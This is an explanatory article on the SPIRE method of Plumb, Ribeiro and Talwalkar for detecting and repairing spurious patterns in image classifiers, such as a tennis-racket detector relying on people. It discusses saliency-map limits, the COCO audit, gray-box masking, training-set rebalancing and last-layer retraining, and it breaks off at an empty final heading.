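# Finding and fixing spurious patterns in image classifiers: the method of Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar

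## What a spurious pattern is, and why saliency maps are a weak test for one

An image classifier is a program that judges what is in a photograph, for instance whether it shows a tennis racket. Engineers train it on many labeled photographs, and training rewards the use of any regularity in the pixels that leads to the right label. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) calls a pattern spurious when the model relies on something in the image that does not fit what people know about the task and that will not hold on other data. The paper's method, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), looks for such patterns and then retrains the model to rely on them less.

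Gregory Plumb was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where Ameet Talwalkar was on the faculty, and Marco Tulio Ribeiro worked at Microsoft Research. The project seems to have begun in the summer of 2020, when Plumb interned at Microsoft Research and worked on finding and correcting spurious correlations in image classifiers.

### The tennis-racket classifier

The paper's running example is a network that detects tennis rackets. It was trained on photographs from COCO, a large public set of everyday scenes with each object outlined. The network detects the racket in 86.6% of photographs that contain a racket and a person, and in 41.2% of those that contain a racket but no person. All the photographs in which it detects a racket that isn't there contain people.

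This is probably because a person was a useful clue during training. About 99% of COCO's racket photographs also contain a person, compared with 54% of all its photographs.

The paper calls the object the model should detect Main (here the racket) and the other object it may be relying on Spurious (here the person). The photographs fall into four splits, depending on which of the two objects they contain, if any. The counts and errors below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded frequencies.

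| Split | Contents | Photographs per 10,000 | Accuracy | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | racket and person | 300 | 86.6% | 40 |
| Just Main | racket, no person | 3 | 41.2% | 2 |
| Just Spurious | person, no racket | 5,100 | 99.5% | 26 |
| Neither | no racket, no person | 4,600 | about 100% | 0 |

Two differences in accuracy summarize how much the spurious pattern hurts the classifier. The recall gap, between Both and Just Main, is 45.4 points here. The hallucination gap, between Neither and Just Spurious, is 0.5 points.

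Half a point is far less than 45, but it still matters because rackets are rare and people are common, so even a tiny error rate on Just Spurious applies to half the dataset. Plumb and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the model's errors come from that split, which agrees with the table (26 of 68). The recall gap is much larger but accounts for only about two of the 68 errors, because COCO has hardly any of the photographs that would expose it. Overall accuracy on COCO would therefore give little reason to worry, but the problem would show up quickly if someone used the model on a shop's product photographs of rackets on white backgrounds.

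*SpurLens* (2025) computes comparable gaps for multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text. It uses an object detector to find the suspicious cue. On 20 pairs of COCO objects and cues, the resulting gaps correlated at 0.988 with gaps based on human labels.

A gap is still indirect evidence. Photographs of rackets without people probably differ from the others in more ways than the missing person. The racket may be smaller or half hidden in a bag, and some of the 45 points could come from those differences.

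### Correlation, reliance and spurious reliance

Rackets and people appear together in the photographs, which is a correlation in the data. A model relies on that correlation if its answer about the racket depends on whether a person is there. Whether that reliance is spurious depends on the task, so someone who knows the task has to judge it.

A model does not always rely on a strong correlation in its training data. Plumb and colleagues took 13 pairs of COCO objects and built training sets in which the correlation between the two objects was increasingly strong. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the resulting models lost little or no accuracy on test images where the second object did not help predict the first, so they had mostly not relied on the correlation.

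A model can also rely on an object that is not correlated with the one it is meant to detect. On the full COCO dataset, SPIRE flagged a toothbrush detector for relying on people, although people appear in 54% of photographs with toothbrushes and 54% of those without. It also flagged a bird detector for relying on sheep, although the correlation between the two is about zero. An audit therefore has to test the model, because one that looks only at the training data will flag harmless pairs and miss some harmful ones.

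Whether a pattern is spurious can be less obvious than in the racket case. The paper's list includes a fork detector that relies on dining tables. This reliance is a fault if the model needs to find forks anywhere, but arguably reasonable if it will only be used on images of kitchens. With SPIRE, the user decides which patterns are spurious.

### Looking for the pattern with saliency maps

The most common way to look for spurious patterns was to use explanation methods, often saliency maps in the case of images. A saliency map marks the pixels that an explanation method rates as important to one prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient to show, for each pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.

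To check the racket model this way, a user looks at a photograph's saliency map and decides whether the bright pixels mean that the model is using the person. The user then repeats this for many more photographs and judges whether the results form a consistent pattern. This is slow, and both judgments involve guesswork.

Plumb and colleagues show a photograph of a person with a racket in which the model relies on the person to detect the racket. The model stops detecting the racket when they remove the person, and still detects one when they remove only the racket. Yet a viewer might well conclude from the photograph's gradient map that the person plays no part. One hand-picked example doesn't show how often maps mislead, but the model's reliance on people is not limited to this photograph. Hiding the people changes the model's answer for 63% of such photographs.

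Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a reason to expect this. A gradient describes how the model responds to a tiny change in the image, but removing a person is a large change, so the gradient need not predict its effect.

Sometimes a classifier makes an error because of something in its training images that is absent from the test image. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model mistakes a sheep for a cow because of a colored patch on photographs in its training set. Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, highlights the sheep. It cannot highlight the patch, because the test photograph doesn't have one.

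*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of saliency maps for mammograms, checks the map and the classifier separately. One test measures whether the map marks the pixels that the classifier uses, and the other measures whether the classifier uses the lesion. The second test fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measures how far the classifier's score drops, and subtracts the average drop caused by filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere in the breast.

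### Two tests of the maps

Saliency maps are hard to grade because the correct map is usually unknown. A map that highlights the bat in a baseball photograph is correct only if the model uses the bat. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, avoid this problem by training models to follow known rules. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black images with up to three white shapes: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They choose a rule, label the images by it, train a network on them, and check that the network follows the rule on every combination of shapes. Then they compare what a saliency method highlights with the shapes that the rule uses.

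Two of the seven rules involve a single shape, such as "yes if the large box is there". The other five involve several. For example, one depends on the small box when the large box is present and on the letter when the large box is absent. Kim and colleagues ran 10 leading saliency methods on models for all seven rules.

Most methods did reasonably well on average on the single-shape rules, but none met the paper's standard of correctness on the five complex rules. That standard was an overlap above 0.5 between the highlighted region and the right one, where overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Results were slightly better on a second measure, the proportion of total importance that lands on the right shapes. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly passed 50% on average, but only one variant of LRP, on one complex rule, passed for every combination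 of shapes tested. The maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every shape in the image whatever the rule was, so a user could not have used them to tell the rules apart.

The methods' scores fell further when the backgrounds were baseball stadiums instead of plain black, which suggests that the methods would not do better on real photographs than on white boxes. The complex rules also seem more relevant here than the single-shape rules, because the racket model's answers depend on both the racket and the person.

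A person might still catch the problem using a map that gets a poor grade. In one well-known success, from 2016, Ribeiro and two colleagues used an explanation method called LIME to show that a network was recognizing wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite that case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and ask whether explanations help someone who does not know what the spurious signal is.

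They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and always tied it to one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to clean images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

When the tag was in the image, saliency maps of the spurious models highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that ignored it, so a user looking for tags would raise false alarms. None of the map methods worked for the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

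To test whether saliency maps reveal spurious signals that a user doesn't already know about, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on clean images. They reasoned that a user cannot notice a defect if the maps look alike. The tag experiments support their conclusion less strongly than they suggest, because the maps did differ. For three of the four map methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is around the level they consider weak by their own rule of thumb.

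Their user study is more convincing. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Only one of two groups was warned beforehand about possible spurious signals. When the model did rely on a spurious signal, the unwarned participants gave it a median rating of 3 with each of three types of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Warned participants with saliency maps still gave it a 3. Only the warned participants using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how far a model depends on a concept the user has named, so these participants could test directly for a particular signal they suspected.

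Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this. They object that similarity scores are hard to interpret, and show that a heat map of pure noise can score 0.965 on the measure for known signals, where a perfect map scores 1. They instead train a second classifier to predict, from the explanation alone, whether the model being explained is spurious. On images of simple shapes, its predictions from saliency maps were correct 72% to 83% of the time, against 50% for chance. So the maps contain information about spurious reliance, often in a form that people can't see. But the second classifier was trained on maps from 140 models whose status was already known, and a user with one suspect model doesn't have such a set.

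### Interpretability methods as diagnostics

These results fit a view that Plumb and Talwalkar had already put forward with three colleagues in the 2021 article on gradients and large changes. In it, Chen and colleagues complain that researchers build interpretability methods to meet narrow technical objectives and then advertise them for broad purposes like "debugging" or "trust". They would rather treat each method as a diagnostic, as doctors do with their instruments. An X-ray is good for finding a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor for finding an irregular rhythm, but doctors don't expect either to give them a general understanding of the patient's health.

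On this view, a method needs a target use case, which is a problem specific enough that one can check whether the method solves it. In the article's example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects. She and a researcher narrow this to detecting spurious correlations, and then to detecting reliance between two objects that tend to appear together, such as a racket and a person. They treat objects that seldom appear together as a separate problem, because with few joint examples it is harder to tell whether the model's output for one object depends on the other.

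The article then distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate when they evaluate explanations. An explanation is faithful if it meets its technical objective, for instance if removing the pixels it marks changes the prediction. It is useful if a person can do the job with it. Faithfulness is easier to test and makes a reasonable first check, but a faithful map may still not show the data scientist whether the model relies on the person to detect the racket. SMERF tests faithfulness in this sense, and the 200-person study tests usefulness.

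User studies are expensive, so the article also proposes simulating them. The group built a version of this a year later. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train an algorithm on the information that a study participant would see and measure how often it gets the answer right. In a 2025 talk in Columbia University's *Foundations Seminar*, Talwalkar again urged researchers to fit their methods and evaluations to concrete tasks.

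For the racket problem, the 2021 article proposes training models with and without the planted correlation, scoring each explanation by how much it focuses on the spurious object, and then testing whether data scientists can pick out the bad models. The article reports no results from this plan. When Plumb and colleagues took up the same use case a few months later, they edited the photographs instead of using saliency maps.

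## Finding a pattern by hiding an object and counting changed predictions

SPIRE first hides the people in photographs of tennis rackets and counts how often the model's prediction about the racket changes. The model classifies each training photograph in Both (racket and person) twice, once unaltered and once with gray boxes covering the people. The two predictions differ for 63% of the photographs.

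More generally, let f(x) be the model's yes-or-no answer about Main for photograph x, and let x′ be the copy with Spurious covered. Then

score(Main, Spurious) = (number of x in Both with f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / (number of x in Both).

A change in either direction counts, from yes to no or from no to yes.

To cover an object, Plumb and colleagues take its outline from COCO's annotations, draw a rectangle around it and fill the rectangle with gray. They leave Main uncovered, because if the rectangle also hid the racket, "no racket" would be a reasonable answer and a changed prediction would no longer suggest that anything was wrong.

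The paper calls this number an explanation, although it looks nothing like a saliency map. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) define a family of explanations by three choices: how to remove a feature, which part of the model's behavior to watch, and how to summarize the effect. SPIRE covers the object with a gray box, watches the model's yes-or-no answer, and reports the percentage of answers that change. Plumb and colleagues also class the result as a global counterfactual explanation, a term that Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* for explanations of what separates groups of data points. It is "global" because it describes the model's behavior over a group of images. The explanation is fairly limited, since it doesn't show whether the model uses the player's clothes, posture or outstretched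 arm.

Before SPIRE, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested classifiers in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* by removing objects from COCO photographs one at a time and having a second network paint in a plausible background. A keyboard detector should score a photograph of a desk higher with the monitor removed than with the keyboard removed. Their classifier got such comparisons wrong for 34% of photographs when they used the most damaging removal, and for 24% when they averaged over the removals. Those figures measure how much a model depends on surrounding objects in general. SPIRE scores each pair of objects separately, so the user gets a list of specific patterns that may be spurious.

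### The audit of COCO

Plumb and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a small and widely used image network, to detect all of COCO's object types at once, then applied the test to it. About 2,700 pairs had at least 25 training photographs in Both. For 29 of these pairs, around 1%, covering Spurious changed the prediction about Main at least 40% of the time. Some of the 29 are listed below.

| Main | Spurious | Photographs of Main that contain Spurious | All photographs that contain Spurious |
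| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tie | cat | 1% | 4% |
| bird | sheep | 1% | 1% |
| dog | sheep | 3% | 1% |
| frisbee | dog | 24% | 4% |
| fork | dining table | 76% | 10% |
| tie | person | 95% | 54% |

The tie and the cat form a negative pattern, in which the presence of one object makes the model less likely to predict the other. Cats are rarer in photographs of ties than elsewhere, so the model can gain a little accuracy by treating a cat as a sign that there is no tie. According to Plumb and colleagues, earlier methods had found only positive patterns. The score counts changes in both directions, so telling the two kinds apart requires the recall and hallucination gaps, which should be negative for a negative pattern.

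### Correlation without reliance

A model can ignore even a very strong correlation, as happened with 5 of the 13 pairs in the controlled experiment by Plumb and colleagues. Each training set had 2,000 photographs, and Main and Spurious each appeared in half of them. The sets differed only in the share of photographs with Spurious that also contained Main, which ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%. The researchers judged reliance by the loss of accuracy on the balanced distribution, where Spurious appears in half the images with Main and half the images without it.

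At the top of that range, a model could have been right about Main 97.5% of the time just by detecting whether Spurious was present. Perhaps Main was easy enough to recognize in the five pairs that this shortcut would have helped little.

This experiment also gives some evidence that SPIRE's score measures reliance, because the loss of accuracy is a separate sign of reliance. The score generally responded more to the correlation for the other eight pairs than for these five. But Plumb and colleagues show this only as a plot of rescaled curves and don't quantify the agreement. The result supports using the score to rank pairs, but it gives little evidence about whether 40% is a good cutoff.

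### From a changed answer to a spurious pattern

Plumb and colleagues don't set out their inference in steps. The reconstruction below, and most of the doubts about it, are not theirs.

1. Covering the person doesn't change the right answer, because the racket is still there and visible.
2. The two versions of the photograph differ only in whether they show the person.
3. If the model's answer changes anyway, the model was relying on the person.
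4. Someone who knows the task judges that this reliance is spurious.

We can fairly safely assume that the right answer stays the same, because the method takes care to keep Main visible. The assumption is weaker for objects that are hard to recognize without their surroundings. For example, a tie usually lies within the outline of the person wearing it, so covering the person leaves a strip of cloth on a gray rectangle, which even a human might hesitate to call a tie.

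The idea that only the person differs is more doubtful. A box around a tennis player also hides part of the court, which isn't one of COCO's object types. A box around a dining table also hides the plates and cups next to the fork, so a fork detector that appears to rely on the table may be relying on the plates. Still, two versions of one photograph have far more in common than two groups of different photographs, which is the paper's reason for editing images.

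If both assumptions hold, a changed answer shows reliance, but the model may rely on the object even if its answer stays the same. Suppose the model answers yes when its score is above 0.5. If covering the person lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55, SPIRE doesn't count the change, but it would count a drop from 0.51 to 0.49. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the drop in score for this reason. The threshold might also explain why the bird detector seems to rely on sheep when there is no correlation to learn from. If birds in photographs of sheep tend to be small and far away, their scores may be close to 0.5, and almost any edit could change the answer.

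The final judgment is easy for the tie and the cat, because a cat in the picture doesn't change whether an object is a tie. It is harder for the fork and the dining table, where even a score of 90% would not be enough to decide.

### The gray-box objection

The model saw no gray boxes in training, so its answer might change because of the box and not because the person is gone. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that this is a real problem. They blacked out small squares in photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with one label per image. A ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as the one in the COCO audit, soon changed its answers even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. It often switched to "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of squares. The researchers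 found the same problem with a ResNet-18 and with other fill colors.

Their test is harsher than SPIRE's in two ways. Dozens of scattered squares look more like a crossword puzzle than one rectangle does, and the effect was smaller for very large squares. An ImageNet model also predicts only one class, so "crossword puzzle" replaces the right answer, while the COCO model makes a separate prediction for each object.

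Jain and colleagues ran a test closer to SPIRE's setting on 21,634 COCO photographs of people. They hid the people and compared which other objects a model detected before and after. Detections changed more for a ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer, a type of network that let them delete the region instead of painting over it. This fits the objection, but it could also mean that the ResNet relied more on people.

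Plumb and colleagues answer the objection with two checks. Across the pairs in the audit, covering an object changed the prediction only 10.0% of the time on average, with a median of 7.7%, so they conclude that gray boxes are unlikely to explain scores above 40%. They also checked the recall and hallucination gaps for the 29 pairs, which generally had the expected sign.

The gaps seem to be the stronger check because they come from unedited photographs, so a gray box can't have caused them. Other differences between photographs with and without people can distort the gaps, but not a comparison between two versions of the same photograph. If both methods identify the same pair, a false alarm would need two unrelated causes.

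The 10% average is less reassuring because it mixes boxes of very different sizes. A box over a distant sheep may be tiny, while one over a tennis player can fill much of the picture. A fairer baseline would put a box of the same size elsewhere in the photograph, much as the mammogram audit did with patches of breast tissue.

Other researchers restrict which objects they remove. Shetty and colleagues left out objects that took up 30% or more of the image, because their painting network struggled with large holes. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses only objects that fill between 1.5% and 20% of the image and whose boxes barely overlap with others. Wang and Lu discard image pairs with conspicuous editing artifacts, which would probably exclude pairs made with plain gray rectangles.

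Plumb and colleagues tested a runway classifier that relied on airplanes. Covering the airplanes with gray boxes changed about 53% of its predictions, while painting them out along their outlines changed about 43%. Most of the effect therefore remained without the box, at least for runways and airplanes, though the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the box itself contributes.

### Small samples and combined cues

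Sampling error is a separate concern for pairs that barely qualified for the audit. If a pair has 25 photographs in Both and ten predictions change, its measured rate is 40%, just enough to be listed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 61%. Chance alone probably didn't produce much of the list, because a pair with a true rate of 10% would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten or more changes. But a pair with a true rate of 25% would be listed about 7% of the time, and a pair with a true rate of 50% would be missed about 11% of the time.

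The gaps can also be noisy. When a split had too few COCO photographs, Plumb and colleagues added images from Google until it had at least 30. An accuracy measured on 30 images has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

This affects negative patterns most, as the paper acknowledges, because few photographs fall in Both when two objects tend to appear apart. Ties and cats appear together in roughly 3 of every 10,000 COCO photographs, about as rarely as rackets appear without people, which happens in 34 photographs in the whole dataset. Even rarer pairs fell below the minimum of 25, so the audit may have skipped some of the strongest negative patterns. Plumb and colleagues suggest starting from groups other than Both. For example, a user could paste cats into photographs of ties and count how many predictions change.

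SPIRE also hides only one type of object at a time. According to the audit, the frisbee detector relies on people and on dogs. In a photograph with both, covering either one may not change the prediction because the other is still visible. Both scores would then be too low. The paper leaves patterns that involve several objects to future work.

### Deleting patches from a vision transformer

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues use the same leave-one-out logic without a gray box. Their vision transformers cut each photograph into 196 small squares and turn each into a unit called a token. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so the researchers can delete one instead of painting over it. Jain and colleagues had found that deleting tokens avoids most of the bias from masking.

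Kang and colleagues delete each token (a square of the image) in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the largest fall from a token outside the main object's bounding box by the largest fall from a token inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential token is outside the box.

They computed this ratio for about 39,000 ImageNet photographs and three transformers with the same architecture but different training methods. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the average was 0.64 for the model trained on labels in the ordinary way and 0.35 for one trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. So reliance on the surroundings depends on the training method as well as the data. Space bars, hockey pucks and ping-pong balls had some of the highest ratios. In several sports classes, the models tended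 to rely on the people, as the racket detector did.

This test needs only a box around the main object, while SPIRE needs to know where the suspected object is. The test can therefore find cues that nobody has annotated, and it found watermarks. But the ratio doesn't identify the cue, so Kang and colleagues had to look through several hundred photographs to find the causes. Some high ratios may also be harmless. For example, the influential squares around a space bar presumably show the rest of the keyboard, which is good evidence for a space bar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the ratio against known cases of spurious reliance.

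Each token covers only about 0.5% of the picture, so deleting one leaves most of a tennis player in place. The test could miss a model's reliance on people for the same reason that SPIRE could miss the frisbee detector's reliance on dogs. One could combine the two methods by deleting all of the player's tokens at once and counting the changed answers. That would remove the gray box, but it would work only for transformers, and some of the court would still disappear with the player.

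## Fixing a pattern by rebalancing the training images

During training, the presence of a person was a useful clue that an image contained a racket. SPIRE's second step changes the training images so that people no longer help predict rackets, and then retrains the model.

Plumb and colleagues aim for the balanced distribution, in which Spurious appears in half of the images with Main and half of those without. They keep the overall share of images with Main unchanged. For the racket data, this means about 150 photographs per 10,000 in each of Both and Just Main, and about 4,850 in each of Just Spurious and Neither.

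The method also uses this balanced mix to evaluate models. It estimates a model's accuracy on the mix by measuring accuracy on unedited photographs from each split and reweighting the results. The racket detector finds about 86% of the rackets in COCO, but it would find only about 64% on the balanced distribution (the average of 86.6% and 41.2%).

Plumb and colleagues consider one half a more conservative choice than Spurious's overall frequency, which would also make the two objects independent. Dining tables appear in 76% of fork photographs but only 10% of all photographs, so using the overall frequency would turn a 3:1 majority of forks with tables into a 1:9 minority.

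SPIRE moves the training set toward this mix by adding edited copies of photographs, called counterfactual images. It removes an object by covering it with a gray box, as in the audit, and adds one by pasting in a cutout from another photograph. If SPIRE added only the audit images in which the people are covered and the rackets are visible, every image with a gray box would contain a racket, and the model might learn to associate gray boxes with rackets. SPIRE's second goal is therefore for half of the images with any given artifact, such as a gray box, to contain Main.

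### Balancing 200 photographs

Suppose a training set has 200 photographs, half with Main and half with Spurious. Let p be the share of photographs with Spurious that also contain Main. The table gives the size of each split before and after editing, for SPIRE and for QCEC, the training method that Shetty and colleagues based on their object removal.

| Training set | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither |
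| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.9, before editing | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| p = 0.9, after SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| p = 0.9, after QCEC | 90 | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| p = 0.1, before editing | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| p = 0.1, after SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| p = 0.1, after QCEC | 10 | 95 | 95 | 190 |

At p = 0.9, SPIRE removes Main or Spurious from photographs in Both and adds Main or Spurious to photographs in Neither. It makes each of these four edits with probability (2p − 1)/(2p) = 0.8/1.8 = 4/9, which gives 40 copies of each kind. Just Main receives 40 copies from Both and 40 from Neither, so it grows from 10 to 90, and so does Just Spurious. The original photographs stay in their groups. The editing artifacts are also balanced, because Main appears in 40 of the 80 copies with a gray box and 40 of the 80 with a pasted object.

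QCEC removes Main or Spurious from every photograph that contains either, choosing at random when both are present, whatever the proportions in the data. The 90 photographs in Both yield 45 copies for each of the two small splits, and the 20 photographs in those splits yield 20 more for Neither. Afterwards, Main appears in 62% of the images with Spurious and 33% of those without, so Spurious still helps a model predict Main, though less than before.

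At p = 0.1 the objects tend to appear separately, so SPIRE has to add images to Both and Neither. A single edit has to add an object to move a photograph into Both, or remove one to move it into Neither. As a result, all 80 copies with a pasted object contain Main, and none of the 80 with a gray box do. The presence of Spurious no longer helps predict Main, but the model could label 160 of the 360 images correctly just by checking for a pasted object or a gray box.

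### Rare objects

Main is usually rare in real data, which makes the exact balanced distribution impractical. SPIRE would have to make far more edited images without Main than with it, so editing artifacts would become a clue that Main is absent. If Spurious is rare too, the edited images in Just Spurious could outnumber the originals by 100 to 1.

SPIRE settles for making Main equally likely with and without Spurious. If the two objects tend to appear together, it takes photographs from Both and makes δ copies without Spurious and δ copies without Main, where δ is the smallest positive solution of

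|Both| / (|Both| + |Just Spurious| + δ) = (|Just Main| + δ) / (|Just Main| + |Neither| + δ).

In an invented dataset, 90 photographs are in Both, 10 in Just Main, 360 in Just Spurious and 500 in Neither. Main appears in 20% of the photographs with Spurious and 2% of the others. The equation becomes 90/(450 + δ) = (10 + δ)/(510 + δ), or δ² + 370δ − 41,400 = 0, which gives δ = 90. Main then appears in one in six images both with Spurious (90 of 540) and without it (100 of 600). For the racket data, δ is roughly 255 per 10,000 photographs.

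If the objects tend to appear apart, SPIRE pastes Spurious into equal numbers of photographs with and without Main. Half of the pasted images then contain Main, so this rule avoids the problem at p = 0.1. (The paper has a separate rule for tasks where editing an object cannot change the label.)

The artifacts may still help a model predict Main. In the invented example, half of the images with a gray box contain Main, compared with one in six overall, so Main is more likely when a box is present. Plumb and colleagues considered matching the overall share instead, which would make the box uninformative. They chose one half because a model that relied on the box alone would then do as badly as possible, but they say it is unclear which choice is right.

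### The controlled benchmark

Plumb and colleagues first compared SPIRE with five earlier methods on the 8 COCO pairs where the model came to rely on the planted correlation, running eight trials per pair. RRR and CDEP penalize the model for using parts of the image that should not matter. QCEC and GS train on edited images.

The fifth is Feature Splitting, from Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. A network's last layer computes its answer from a list of features, and this method divides the list in two. When a training photograph shows skis without a skier, the method lets the network learn only through the first half and holds the second half at its recent average. It uses both halves for all other photographs. The first half should come to represent the skis and the second half their usual surroundings.

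SPIRE produced the most accurate models on the balanced distribution when the correlation was strong in either direction (p of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2). At p = 0.4 and 0.6, no method made much difference, probably because the models had hardly learned the pattern. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found something similar for other repair methods, which did not help substantially on artificial images of digits until the correlation passed 85%. The results on chest X-rays were more variable.

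Most of the competing methods helped when p was 0.9 or more, but only Feature Splitting helped with negative patterns, and only slightly. SPIRE's gains at low p are somewhat surprising given the artifact problem. Perhaps the models didn't learn to use signs of editing, or perhaps using them did little harm on unedited photographs.

SPIRE's advantage might have come from its gray boxes, since QCEC and GS paint in a background instead. To check, Plumb and colleagues tested versions of QCEC and GS that kept only each method's choice of which objects to remove and covered those objects with gray boxes. SPIRE still did best on balanced accuracy and the recall gap, although the other methods did somewhat better on the hallucination gap. This is the most direct evidence that the proportions matter, and not just the editing.

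### The full COCO dataset

The harder test was repairing all 29 patterns from the audit in one model. Because most objects are rare, Plumb and colleagues measured performance with average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the model's detections that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it detects. Lowering the score needed for a "yes" usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Plumb and colleagues similarly averaged the two gaps over the range of recall.

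| Measure | Original model | SPIRE | Feature Splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP on the balanced distribution | 46.2 | 47.3 (0.5) | 44.7 (1.9) |
| Mean AP on COCO as it is | 64.1 | 63.7 (0.1) | 62.5 (1.0) |
| Change in recall gap | | −14.2% | +9.7% |
| Change in hallucination gap | | −28.1% | +25.7% |
| Mean AP on UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 (1.3) | 39.6 (2.1) |
| Mean AP on SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 (0.5) | 18.6 (0.3) |

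The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations, over eight trials, of the change from the original model. UnRel and SpatialSense are datasets of images showing objects in unusual contexts, and the models were not trained on either.

The improvement on the balanced distribution is consistent but small, averaging 1.1 points, with gains for 21 of the 29 pairs. The 2.4-point gain on UnRel is more impressive. The 0.4-point gain on SpatialSense is less than one standard deviation and could easily be noise. The gaps shrank by larger percentages, but about six-sevenths of the recall gap and almost three-quarters of the hallucination gap remained.

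The comparison may be unfair to Feature Splitting. Plumb and colleagues had trouble tuning it and used its default setting. They also suggest that dividing the features in two becomes less plausible as the number of patterns grows, but Singh and colleagues repaired 20 pairs at once on a version of COCO. AP for objects without their usual companion rose from 24.5 to 28.8, with almost no loss when the companion was present. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the method from scratch in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* and confirmed gains on three of four datasets.

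Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar attribute SPIRE's gains on new datasets to its focus on specific patterns. However, Shetty and colleagues raised mean AP on UnRel from 50 to 54 by removing objects at random. They used a different network and a wider set of objects, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but some of the benefit evidently doesn't require knowing the pattern.

### Retraining only the last layer

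For each affected object, Plumb and colleagues retrained only the part of the last layer that predicts that object. The last layer takes a weighted sum of features, so retraining it can make features of people count for less and features of rackets count for more, but it cannot create new features. In a tuning test on one pair, retraining only this part gave a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 69.4% for retraining the whole network. That difference is smaller than the spread between trials, so the main advantage is probably that it takes less computation.

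Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) explain why it can work in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%, and rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight. They also found that retraining works considerably better on held-out photographs than on reused training photographs. SPIRE edits and reuses the training set, so it may improve accuracy less than it could.

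However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that models repaired by retraining the last layer can improve on their worst group and still be susceptible to spurious correlations. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that early layers mostly pick up the spurious cue, while deep layers mostly lose information about the real object. Retraining the last layer cannot recover that information.

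The results of retraining seem to depend heavily on how the network was first trained. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained bird classifiers on edited images. When the network had already learned general features from ImageNet, retraining all of it gave 98.2% accuracy on the worst group, and retraining only the last layer gave 95.7%. For a network trained from scratch on a different task, the figures were 71.3% and 19.0%. SPIRE's network was pretrained, which is the more favorable case.

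### When repair gains little

A method can shrink the gaps by making the model worse. If the racket detector found only 41.2% of the rackets in Both, its recall gap would be zero, but it would be less useful. In the benchmark, QCEC and GS shrank the gaps substantially but lost balanced accuracy whenever p was below 0.9. SPIRE did better than this on average, since it raised balanced AP. Still, part of its effect is to trade accuracy on some images for accuracy on others. For rackets, the recall gap fell by 31.4%, but recall fell on Both as well as rising on Just Main, and balanced AP rose by only 0.6 points.

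Rebalancing also does little when the training images contain no correlation to remove. The toothbrush detector relies on people even though people and toothbrushes are not correlated in its training images, so δ is close to zero and SPIRE adds almost nothing. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective for such patterns.

A repair also isn't always worthwhile. The repaired model loses 0.4 points of mean AP on the unmodified COCO dataset. Someone who is sure that future photographs will resemble COCO would be accepting that loss for protection they don't need.

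### Fixing one pattern can strengthen another

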